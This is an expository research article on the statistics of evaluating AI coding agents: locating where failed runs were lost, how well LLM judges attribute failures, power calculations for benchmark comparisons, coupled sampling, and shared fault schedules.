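A developer who runs a language model can usually record the probability of each token. A correction based on these probabilities is unbiased only if they are recorded after temperature and top-p are applied, because the software samples from the adjusted probabilities. An agent has too many possible commands to add up all their values, but the developer can draw a few extra commands from the same history without executing them. The correction is then the average estimated value of the extra commands minus that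 of the command the agent took. It is zero on average because all these commands come from the same distribution, and the developer doesn't need to know the probabilities to compute it. If the values are exact, k extra draws reduce the variance from that decision to 1/k of its original size.

The values are harder to get. Poker researchers can get them by solving a simplified game or letting a program play against itself, but software repair has no comparable source. Restarting the agent many times from a given step gives an estimate, though this can easily use more runs than the correction saves. Once trained, a network that predicts success from the history would take less compute to use.

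Even a rough predictor can help if the evaluator scales its corrections well. If r is the correlation between the corrections and the results, the best scaling leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance in the results. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number of runs needed for the same precision by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce it by about four fifths. In the example where the evaluator overrated the raise, multiplying the corrections by 8/18 would remove all the noise from that decision.

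*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials (2026)* tests a related idea on language models, using functions that play a role similar to values. It estimates losses and divergences between models, not an agent's success at a task. On some prompts the method had higher variance than plain sampling, so the paper also tests a version with a fitted scaling factor.

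Outside games, an evaluator also rarely knows how likely a tool is to time out or what a website will return, so luck from these events stays in the result. This makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it, because each correction for the agent's own random choices averages to zero even when the other luck isn't corrected for.

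## At which step was a failed run lost?

When a coding agent fails after 60 steps, a developer needs to know which steps to inspect. A drop in the value V(h_t), the agent's chance of success if it continues from step t, shows where the agent lost the task. Shen and colleagues measured this value by restarting two coding agents from many points in each agent's own failed runs. They then compared the drops with the steps that language models labeled as the cause of failure when given the same runs.

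### Restarting a run from the middle

The main agent, Qwen3.6-27B, had up to 100 steps per task and worked in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system, without network access. For each failed run, Shen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They started a new container and repeated the recorded commands in order. After each step they compared the output and the files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps, and dropped the run if anything else differed. They saved the container every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that.
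2. From each saved point, they let the agent continue eight times with the recorded history, its remaining steps and a new random seed. The share of continuations that passed the task's tests is the estimate of V.
3. Where the estimates at neighbouring points fell by at least 0.25, they tested the midpoint and continued in the half with the larger drop until it lay between two consecutive steps. They did this for up to three pairs of points.
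4. They raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
5. To certify a point of no return, they looked for the earliest step at which the upper 95% bound on V was below 0.15. Twenty-four failures in 24 continuations are enough, with a bound of 0.10. A single success raises the bound to 0.19.

The procedure took 331 continuations per run on average, including 55 that only tested the steps the language models had blamed.

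### Cliffs and erosions

The drop at step t is Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t). If the environment is deterministic, this is minus the advantage of the agent's action. The drops of a failed run add up to the success probability p, by the telescoping sum from the previous section, so Δ_t / p is step t's share of the loss.

Shen and colleagues measure how concentrated the loss is:

C = largest drop / sum of all drops

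C is the largest one-step drop in a failed run's value divided by the total drop. It is calculated from a fitted curve that never rises, because random ups and downs in the estimates would otherwise add false drops to the total. A failure is a cliff if C is at least 0.5 and an erosion if it is lower. For example, a run whose value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 in one step and later to 0 is a cliff, with C = 0.83. If the value falls from 0.6 to 0.4, 0.2 and then 0, C is 0.33 and the failure is an erosion. A task is doomed from the start if its success rate p is at most 1/8, since the value then has little room to fall at any step.

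The study covers only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight original runs. These tasks account for 84 of the agent's roughly 380 failed runs, and the analysis includes 47 of those runs. Most of the excluded failures were on tasks that the agent solved once or never. Another 16 were on tasks that it solved seven times, and these failures are the clearest candidates for bad luck. Shen and colleagues left them out because the value in such a run stays near 1 until late.

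Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosions. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first change to the code. The agent was reading something at 81% of these steps, close to the 75% for all steps. The weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, showed much the same pattern in 60 failed runs, with 20 cliffs, 40 erosions and a median position of 27% for the largest drop.

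In one cliff, the agent had to repair a proxy failure in the Requests library. At step 24 it decided that a security fix in Python was the cause, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test the idea. The success rate of continuations fell from 6 in 16 to 2 in 24. In one of the erosions, on the algebra library SymPy, the rate was still 6 in 8 at step 5, then declined over about 20 steps while the agent pursued a mistaken theory about one function.

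### How precise are the curves?

To test their procedure, Shen and colleagues treated the fitted curves as the truth, simulated new continuations from them and searched for the largest drop again. The search found the exact step in 28% of repetitions and came within three steps in 47%. It did better on cliffs (39% exact) than on erosions (22%), where several steps have similar drops. Even with 32 continuations, an estimated value has a standard error of about 0.08, so the procedure often can't identify the larger of two similar drops.

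The point of no return is easier to establish, but despite its name, a run can still succeed after it. A run with a value of 0.1 can pass the test and would still succeed one time in ten. The definition also requires the value to stay low from that step on, but the procedure does not check every later step. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the procedure identified step 76 as the point of no return, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The agent had apparently found a fix in between and then run out of steps before submitting it.

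The shrinking budget affects many other runs. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% used up their remaining steps, and the share was 62% for continuations of runs that had themselves reached the limit. If an agent needs 40 more steps and has exactly 40 left, any wasted step lowers its value, even if it makes no mistake. Shen and colleagues repeated the first round of continuations for ten runs, allowing a full 100 steps from every point. The largest drop stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in four. For the weaker agent, the drop moved later in all ten runs, and 58% of continuations ran out of steps, so that agent's curves largely show when it was running short of steps.

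The analysis had to exclude 24 of the 94 runs because a repeated command gave a different result, for example by printing a random token or listing items in a new order. The remaining runs come from unusually predictable environments. This limits how far the results generalise, but it makes it reasonable to attribute the drops to the agent rather than to randomness in the environment.

### An unlucky draw or a habit?

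A drop doesn't show whether the action behind it was unusual for the agent.

In one failed run on Matplotlib, a plotting library, the agent had to correct the spacing of figures and had just read the relevant class. At step 6 it decided that the fault was in a different class and searched for that one. Nine of 32 continuations (28%) from before this step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. The search itself was harmless, but the agent never recovered from the wrong diagnosis behind it.

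The value of 0.28 before step 6 is already an average over everything the agent might have done next. Suppose that it makes the wrong turn with probability q, after which it always fails, and that its other choices succeed with probability s. Then

0.28 = (1 − q) · s

and many combinations of q and s fit the measurement:

| Probability of the wrong turn (q) | Success after other choices (s) | Drop after the wrong turn | Gain in success from preventing it |
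|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

In the first row, the wrong choice was an unlucky draw, but preventing it would hardly help because the agent usually fails anyway. In the last row, the wrong choice is a habitual mistake that accounts for nearly all failures from this point, and correcting it would more than triple the success rate. The drop is 0.28 in both rows, so only the frequency of the choice can distinguish the two cases.

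That frequency takes little extra work to measure, because each of the 32 continuations from step 5 begins with a new choice at step 6. About two of them would take the wrong turn if q were 0.05, and about 22 if it were 0.70. Deciding which commands count as the same choice is harder. An agent might open a different file at step 6 and still reach the same wrong diagnosis at step 8, so the count should go by diagnosis rather than by exact command.

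Other runs of this task suggest that failure is typical. The agent solved it in two of eight original runs and two of 24 later runs from the start, or one in eight overall.

A drop in value of more than 0.5 alone shows that the agent usually takes a different action at that point. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, proves that an action with probability π(a) can lower the value by at most 1 − π(a), because the value before the action already includes the action's own poor result with weight π(a), and the other choices can at best succeed every time.

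One of the 47 runs meets this condition, a failure on the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Its fitted value fell from about 0.65 to 0 at step 19, so the agent would have made the choice it made there at most 35% of the time. In each of the other 46 runs, the largest drop (C times the fitted starting value) is below 0.5, which is compatible with both a rare slip and the agent's usual choice.

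Habitual mistakes are also hard to find this way. If an agent makes a fatal mistake 95% of the time and otherwise always succeeds, the value before the mistake is 0.05, so the mistake can lower it by only 0.05. That is far below the 0.25 drop that triggers a closer search. The study also excluded most tasks on which the agent succeeds so rarely.

### Critical forks

Li looks at the whole choice rather than at the one action the agent took. The policy variance at a point is the variance of the expected results over the agent's possible actions:

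σ²(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) · A(h, a)²

A point is a critical fork if the variance σ² exceeds a chosen threshold. If there are two options, with probabilities ε and 1 − ε and success rates that differ by D, then σ² = ε(1 − ε)D². For a given D, this is largest when the options are equally likely, and a few draws will then usually show both. If the option with probability ε is rare, it takes about 1/ε draws on average to see it once.

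Li wants to improve training, where the rare option of interest is usually a good one that the model should learn to take. To explain a failure, we also have to know which option is bad. We can't learn this from the policy variance alone, because a fatal slip with a probability of 0.05 and a habitual fatal mistake with a probability of 0.95 have the same variance if the alternative always succeeds. The variance is informative when combined with the value before the fork. In the Matplotlib example, the variance would be 0.004, 0.03 and 0.18 for the three rows of the table.

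The model's probabilities alone can rule out many points, without any continuations, because

σ²(h) ≤ 1 − Σ_a π(a | h)²

If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99, the bound is at most about 0.02, so the choice of that token can't matter much. But a high bound doesn't show that a choice matters. Two phrasings of the same plan with probabilities of 0.5 each give a bound of 0.5, although the choice between them may have no effect. A search for critical forks can also miss erosions, because no single token stands out. A thousand tokens with a policy variance of 0.0001 each add up to 0.1, which is 40% of the largest possible variance of a pass-or-fail outcome.

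Li also calculates what it costs to measure the advantage of the right option in a chain of choices where any wrong one is fatal. If g is the probability of choosing correctly at the fork and P is the chance of success afterwards, the advantage equals the noise in its estimate after

n = (1 − P) / ((1 − g)² P)

continuations. With g = 0.9 and 20 further choices of the same kind, P is 0.12 and n is about 720. The wrong option is much easier to assess, because every continuation from it fails. Shen and colleagues' results have a similar asymmetry, with 24 continuations enough to certify a nearly hopeless position and hundreds often too few to locate the largest drop.

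Li notes that separating an action's effect from the environment's randomness requires repeated continuations from the same history and action, but leaves open how many.

### Judges that read the log

It takes much less work to have a person or a language model read the log of a failed run and name the decisive mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on annotated logs from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but no method identified the decisive step in more than 14.2%.

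Newer methods do better. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) finds the annotated step in 48% of runs from the automatically generated part of the same collection. Those runs last only about nine steps, so a random guess would be right roughly one time in nine. On programming runs averaging 120 steps, the method finds the annotated step only 24% of the time, though that is still far better than guessing.

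The step that lost a run is hard to identify partly because failed runs contain many mistakes. Annotators working for Qi and colleagues found 381 mistakes in 50 failed runs, but only one per run counted as critical. The agent later corrected 62% of the other 331, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. Qi and colleagues' method therefore follows each mistake through the run. It looks for statements or actions that conflict with the instructions or with earlier observations, and requires a quotation as evidence for each. It then checks whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether the mistake left lasting damage. Finally, a language model chooses the critical mistake from those that left lasting damage or took more than half of the run to correct.

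These accuracy figures measure agreement with human readers. Shen and colleagues instead compared the judgments of four language models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) with measured drops in estimated value. They tested 95 steps that at least one of these judges had blamed, with at least 16 continuations on each side of the step. The estimated value did not fall at 64 steps, about two thirds, and fell by 0.2 or more at four. Of 188 answers about failed runs, seven named the step with the largest drop.

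Some of the detail is sampling noise. If the true value is 0.5 both before and after a step, two samples of 16 will show no drop 57% of the time and a spurious drop the other 43%. Harmless steps would therefore show no drop about two thirds of the time, though some steps that show no drop could still have a small real one.

A step can contain a mistake even if the agent's own prospects don't drop there. Qi and colleagues call a step decisive if a correct action there, followed by a correct continuation, would have rescued the run. By that definition, a judge may be right to blame a mistake that the agent makes every time, although such a mistake causes no drop. The low agreement shows that the labels don't locate drops, but the judges may still have read the logs correctly.

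Two other results do count against the judges. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, although their instructions were to count only mistakes that contribute to a wrong outcome. None of the four judges found a mistake in the scikit-learn run with the drop from 0.65 to 0. When Shen and colleagues restarted the agent from scratch with the 81 steps that remained at that point, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts.

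The labels carry some information. The steps labelled by the two GPT-6 judges, plus one step on either side, accounted for 16% of a run's total loss, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step. Qi and colleagues also gave an agent diagnoses of its failures before it retried the failed tasks, and average success on three sets of tasks rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. But some retries can succeed by chance, and the comparison did not include retries without feedback. Diagnoses from a simple prompt raised success to 87.3%, so the more elaborate method added only 1.6 points.

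### When is it worth starting again?

A fresh start gives up the current value V(h_t) in exchange for the chance that a new run succeeds within the remaining steps. If R(b) is the probability that a new run succeeds within b steps, Shen and colleagues restart at the first step where

R(100 − t) − V(h_t) ≥ 0.10

They calculated from the measured curves that restarting at this point raised expected success on the selected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

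This comparison favours the measured curves, because it assumes that a policy based on them never restarts a run that was going to succeed. The judges' policies do restart some of those runs, which accounts for their disadvantage. On the failed runs alone, restarting at the GPT-6 judges' labels would have led to success in 32% of cases, slightly more than the 29% for the measured restart point, partly because only 30 of the 47 runs had such a point.

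Shen and colleagues then carried out eight new runs for each of the 30 restart points. Of these runs, 39% succeeded, compared with the 45% the calculation had predicted and an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 cases, the restart point was the beginning of the run, where restarting and continuing are the same. In those cases, 26% of the new runs succeeded, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 cases, 49% succeeded, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. The advantage appears only where the agent had a history to abandon, which makes it more credible. It is probably somewhat overstated, because the rule tends to pick points where the estimate of V happens to be too low.

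The full procedure is impractical for controlling an agent during a run, because it needs hundreds of continuations and any successful one already solves the task. A practical controller would need to predict V from the history using little compute, and raise few false alarms on runs that are going well.

### Early drops and late drift

The largest drop in value came at a median of 28% of the run, whereas the Toolathlon runs in *Capable but Unreliable* showed no clear difference in tool use until about 75%. The two results don't have to agree, because the agents and tasks were different and the measures respond to different events. Value depends on how the run is likely to end, so it falls as soon as the agent adopts an idea that it will rarely abandon. Overlap with the usual tools changes only once the agent has called an unusual tool or failed to call an expected one.

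Most of the largest drops occurred while the coding agent was reading, which is a normal step, so a list of the tools it used would probably have shown nothing unusual. *Capable but Unreliable* found that runs that strayed from the usual tools earlier were no more likely to fail than runs that strayed later (correlation −0.02). The paper treats this as evidence against a single early mistake, but this comparison would not detect a wrong diagnosis formed while reading.

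Readers of logs often place the mistake somewhere in between. In Qi and colleagues' collection, the annotated errors tend to fall in the middle or later part of the run, after the agent has gathered information. In the 57-step Matplotlib failure, the value fell at step 6, three judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated its diagnosis in full, and o3 blamed step 49, a test that passed. Measuring value and tool use on the same runs would show whether late drift is often the visible result of an early wrong idea.

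Three of the 47 runs were lost late, with their largest drop in the last tenth, and all three had used up their 100 steps. A late restart may leave too few steps for the new run to finish. Shen and colleagues' agent took 61 steps on average, and restarting its failed runs at step 50 would have rescued only 2% of them within the original limit. The late restarts that *Capable but Unreliable* proposes would therefore need a new step budget.

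## How can two agents be compared without mistaking luck for skill?

After adding a restart rule to an agent or retraining its model, a developer needs to know whether the new version is better. Suppose the old version solves 31% of a benchmark's tasks and the new one solves 33%. The gap may come from the change, from lucky sampling, or from a set of tasks that happens to suit the new version.

### Two sources of noise in a score

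If a benchmark has N tasks, an agent solves task i with probability p_i, and the evaluator runs each task K times, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = [Var(p_i) + E(p_i(1 − p_i)) / K] / N

This follows from the law of total variance. The first term is question noise, which arises because tasks differ in difficulty, so another equally good set of N tasks would have given a different average. The second term is sampling noise, plus any randomness in the environment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this split to language models and pointed out that more runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

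The earlier agent always solves 50 of 100 tasks, never solves 20 and solves 30 half the time. Its score has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points with one run per task and 4.1 with four. More runs per task cannot reduce the error below 3.9.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, most of the question noise cancels. The remainder depends on how much the difference in their success probabilities varies from task to task. Suppose a second agent is identical except that it solves the 30 mixed tasks 60% of the time, which makes it 3 points better on average. Question noise alone would give the difference a standard error of 5.5 points if each agent had a separate set of 100 tasks, but 0.5 points if they shared one set. Sampling noise contributes a standard error of 3.8 points with one run per task and about 1 point with 16, so an evaluator who uses shared tasks can detect the improvement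 by repeating the runs.

### Which kind of noise is larger?

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise from questions and the noise from sampling for more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models answered the same questions at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, sampling noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point. Averaging 36 runs in that comparison would therefore reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

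For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates how far apart two models with about 50% accuracy must be for the difference to count as significant at the usual 0.05 threshold:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| One answer per question, scores treated as unrelated | 11 points |
| Many answers per question, scores treated as unrelated | 8 points |
| One answer per question, compared question by question | 8 points |
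| Many answers per question, compared question by question | 2 to 4 points |

Neither improvement achieves much alone, because each leaves one kind of noise in place.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove sampling noise, because this can convert sampling variance into question variance without reducing the total. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. The question variance is then 1/12 and the sampling variance 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This removes the sampling variance but raises the question variance to 1/4, so the total for a single run is unchanged and further runs no longer reduce it. Wang observed the same shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise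 came from sampling at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total hardly changed.

Wang also found a rule of thumb. When two similar models each answer every question once, the standard error of their difference is about

√(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the average success rate. For 500 tasks and p = 0.5, this is 2.2 points, so a difference needs to be about 4.4 points to be significant. The rule follows if success probabilities have a particular U-shaped distribution, with many questions that models nearly always or nearly never answer correctly. It fits most of the benchmarks Wang examined, but it is less accurate for multiple-choice tests on which models do little better than guessing.

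### A two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified

Most papers on coding agents report a single run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations ten times each, and the gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler agent program, for example, one run solved 28.8% of the tasks and another 32.4%. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent differ by two points or more roughly a third of the time.

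Wang's rule implies a standard deviation between runs of √(p(1 − p)/2N) if question noise in the difference is negligible. This gives 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview, which solves 34.4% of the tasks with the program it was trained with, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same value. The formula also gives 1.5 points for Devstral-2 with the simpler program, but they measured 1.1, so the rule gives only a first estimate.

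A power calculation shows how many runs an evaluator needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference between two agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting δ at the 0.05 threshold, each agent needs

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

runs of the whole benchmark. The number 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 2, n is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs, or 9,000 attempts at tasks for the pair. A one-point difference would take 36 runs each. With the smallest standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, 0.7 points, two runs would be enough to detect a two-point difference, and with the largest, 1.8 points, it would take 13.

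This calculation covers only the noise between runs, so a significant result means that one agent is better on these 500 tasks. To conclude that it is better on tasks of this kind, the evaluator also has to allow for question noise. If q is its standard error in the difference, n must satisfy

2σ²/n + q² = (δ/2.8)²

Wang's companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives q as 0.22 points for SWE-bench Verified, which raises the requirement only from nine runs to ten. But the figure apparently comes from checkpoints of models in training, which resemble each other more than rival agents do. If q exceeds 0.71 points, no number of runs is enough to detect a two-point difference with the required reliability. On 500 tasks, q passes that limit when the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the agents' success probabilities reaches 16 percentage points.

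Suppose two agents without any randomness attempt the 500 tasks. The first solves 60 that the second fails, and the second solves 50 that the first fails, so the first is two percentage points ahead. If each of these 110 tasks had been equally likely to favour either agent, a gap of ten tasks or more would still arise about 39% of the time. Repeating the runs would add no information, because the results would be identical.

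Related tasks add further uncertainty, because they tend to be easy or hard together. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. SWE-bench tasks are also grouped by software project, but Wang's figures do not correct for this. Repeated runs of one task form a group too. If an evaluator treats ten runs of each of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results, the standard error for an agent that averages 50% appears to be 0.7 points, when Wang's rule implies about 1.7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

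Repeated runs don't average out the effect of faulty tasks. If the roughly 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI considers broken reject every solution, a two-point advantage on the working tasks would shrink to 1.4 points across the full benchmark, and detecting it would take about 43% more runs.

### Giving both models the same random numbers

Sampling noise also shrinks when both models use the same random numbers to generate their answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) does this at each position in the answers.

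Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick. For every token a in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number V_a between 0 and 1 and converts it into U_a = −ln(−ln V_a), which has what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest

ln π(a) + U_a

This selects each token with exactly its probability π(a). It works as if each token had an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at a rate proportional to the token's probability. The token with the largest sum is the one whose clock rings first, and the chance that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate, which is π(a). In coupled generation, both models use the same numbers U_a but their own probabilities π(a).

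Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and model A gives the right one with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7. With only two options, the trick amounts to drawing a single number V between 0 and 1 and answering correctly if V is below the model's probability:

| Shared number V | Model A | Model B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | right | right | 0.6 |
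| 0.6 to 0.7 | wrong | right | 0.1 |
| above 0.7 | wrong | wrong | 0.3 |

Model A succeeds with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7. Their results differ 10% of the time with coupled draws, compared with 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% with independent draws. B's average lead is 0.1 either way, but coupling lowers the variance of the difference from 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45 to 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. This reduces the number of samples needed for a given precision by 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the 0.05 threshold, the evaluator would need about 71 pairs of answers instead of 353.

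In general, for a given question,

Var(independent) = Var(coupled) + 2 Cov

where Cov is the covariance between the two scores when the models share their random numbers. Coupling helps if the covariance is positive, meaning that the same numbers tend to make both models succeed or both fail. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that it is positive for two-option questions, and for one-token answers if the two models' probabilities are similar enough. With more than two options, two models cannot agree more often than 1 − D, where D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. According to *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024), the Gumbel method often comes close to this limit.

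Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions. Coupling gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for closely related models, such as a model and a copy with its weights rounded to save memory, but disappeared for very different models.

These savings are less useful for multiple-choice tests. When the answer is a single token, the evaluator can read its probability directly from the model without sampling. Miller recommends doing this, and Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge the option for two-option questions. Coupling is more useful for answers that take a model many tokens to work out. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report similar results for school mathematics and short programming problems, but they did not test agents.

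### When coupling changes the ranking

Coupling leaves average scores unchanged, but it can change how often one model beats another. In the two-option example, B wins 28% of comparisons and A wins 18% with independent draws. With coupled draws, B wins 10% and A never wins. B's lead is 10 points in both cases, so the order of two models stays the same, but with three models it can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, in which each model is ranked by its average win rate against the other two:

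| Model | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 16.23% | 3.00% |

Model 1 ranks last when the draws are independent and first when they are coupled. Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may be due to randomness.

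In this example, the coupled ranking matches the order of average success, so it is better for someone who wants correct answers. The other ranking differs because the win rate counts a tie the same as a loss, not because the draws are independent. Model 1 wins least often, but it also loses least often, in 14.70% of comparisons compared with 16.23% for Model 3. If a tie counts as half a win, both methods rank the models 1, 3, 2.

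Independent and coupled sampling can still give different results when ties are counted. Suppose one model gives good, middling and poor answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a second model does so with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second model's wins exceed its losses by 12 percentage points with independent draws and by 13.3 with Gumbel coupling.

The right ranking then depends on its purpose. People who choose between two chatbots receive independently drawn answers, so the independent win rate predicts how often they will prefer each one. The coupled win rate is hard to interpret as a property of the models because it also depends on how the evaluator matches one model's random numbers with the other's, and a different sampler would match them differently. The two methods don't conflict on pass-or-fail tasks, because the evaluator can rank agents by average success and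 use coupling only to make that comparison more precise.

The experimental evidence that coupling changes rankings is modest. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to 500 chat questions from six Llama models, with ten random seeds per question. With independent draws, the original 8-billion-parameter model had an average win rate of 38.6% and a version with weights rounded to 8 bits had 38.3%, which the researchers treated as a tie. With coupled draws, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. Coupling did not reverse the order of any pair of models.

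### Where shared random numbers stop helping

Coupling becomes less useful once two models have written different text, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that even runs of the same agent soon diverge. After that, the random numbers for position 200 might affect a search command in one run and an edit in the other, so sharing them no longer makes the runs succeed or fail together. Coupled generation should therefore help much less with long agent runs than with short answers, though nobody has measured how much less.

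*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) compares simulations that share random seeds and shows that, without correlation, the comparison is as precise as one with independent runs. A negative correlation would make it less precise, as the covariance formula implies. An evaluator can check for either case by comparing the variance of the differences with and without shared seeds.

The models must also share a vocabulary, because otherwise there is no obvious way to match their random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting both models to choose one character at a time, but this requires approximations that could change how well each model performs.

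With hosted models, the evaluator may be unable to control the random numbers. Some services accept a seed, but *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) notes that this makes sampling only "as reproducible as the provider allows". Even if two services accept the same seed, their software may turn it into different random numbers.

### Giving every attempt the same faults

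Evaluators can often give two agents the same randomness in the environment even when they can't match the randomness in the agents' own sampling. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tests every method on the same list of simulated episodes, with the same hidden starting states and observation noise. The plan was to run each of 300 episodes with three sampling seeds, but the published main comparison uses 40 episodes and one seed, so it can't show how much of the remaining variation comes from the agent's own sampling.

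Environment faults are easier to match than tokens because they can be tied to events. *Luck Is Not Skill* ties each fault to the tool, the record it accesses and the number of earlier calls of that kind. It does not use the overall order of calls, because one extra call would then shift every later fault. Two agents that look up the same customer for the second time therefore draw the same fault, whatever else they have done. Their results can still differ, because an earlier action may have changed the record.

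The study used this method to train a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests through office tools. At each training step, the agent attempted the same task eight times, and the attempts that scored above the group's average were reinforced. If each attempt faces different faults, one can score above average only because its tools worked. The study therefore compared training with separate faults for each attempt to training with one fault schedule shared by all eight.

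To measure how much the faults mattered, the study ran the agent eight times under each of eight schedules on 16 tasks. It defines the luck share as

λ = Var(average result per schedule) / Var(all results)

The luck share, λ, was 0.33 to 0.38 before training and 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. The rest of the variance came from the agent's own sampling and from its interaction with the faults, since an agent may survive a fault in one attempt and not in the next. Using the same fault schedule for two attempts multiplies the variance of the difference between them by 1 − λ. Before training, this improved precision as much as running about one and a half times as many comparisons would have.

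The effect on learning is less certain. When tested with tool faults, agents trained on shared schedules succeeded in 66.8% of episodes, compared with 61.8% for the others. The difference, calculated from unrounded rates, was 5.1 points, and it was positive for all three training seeds (4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points). But the study's main criterion, set in advance, was based on success averaged over the whole course of training, and the results did not meet it because one seed showed a slight disadvantage. The results also failed to meet the criterion in a second experiment, where the grader wrongly marked 10% of correct solutions as failures and all eight attempts shared the error. The estimated effect in that experiment was close to zero.

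Better comparisons don't guarantee better training. Training updates the model along a gradient estimated from each group of attempts. Sharing the noise lowered the variance of this estimate by 40% to 63% with tool faults and by 21% to 30% with grading errors. However, the study also includes a simple constructed case where sharing makes the comparisons 9% less noisy but the gradient estimate more than twice as noisy. A shared grading error can erase the information from all eight attempts, whereas separate errors usually leave some of them intact. In the training runs with tool faults, just over half of the groups with a shared schedule had eight identical results, which gave the agent nothing to learn from, compared with about 13% of the groups with separate schedules.

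A shared schedule also gives a poor estimate of a single agent's average success rate. With a luck share of 0.35, eight attempts under one schedule give only as much information about that rate as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.35), or about 2.3, independent attempts. To get both a precise comparison and a reliable average, an evaluator should therefore draw many schedules and run both agents on each.

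## Which errors disappear when an agent votes over many samples?

Agents can also reduce their own sampling noise by majority voting, in which an agent draws several answers to the same question and uses the most common one. Voting helps identify the cause of an error, because it usually removes errors that came from an unlucky draw but makes an error more certain if the model's most likely answer is wrong.

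### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. If it votes five times independently, the right answer needs at least three votes:

Pr[majority is right] = Σ C(5, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(5−c), for c = 3, 4 and 5

If each independent sample has a 60% chance of being correct, a majority of five votes is correct 68% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, the majority is correct only 32% of the time. With 101 votes, these figures become 98% and 2%. As the number of votes grows, voting almost always selects the model's most probable answer. This can differ from the answer greedy decoding gives, because voting adds up the probability of all the wordings and lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer.

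An average over many questions can hide both effects. Suppose p is 0.8 on 60 questions and 0.3 on 40. Accuracy is 60% with a single answer and 63% with five votes. With very many votes it returns to 60%, because the agent gets the 60 questions right every time and the 40 wrong every time. An evaluator has to look at each question separately to find out which errors voting removes.

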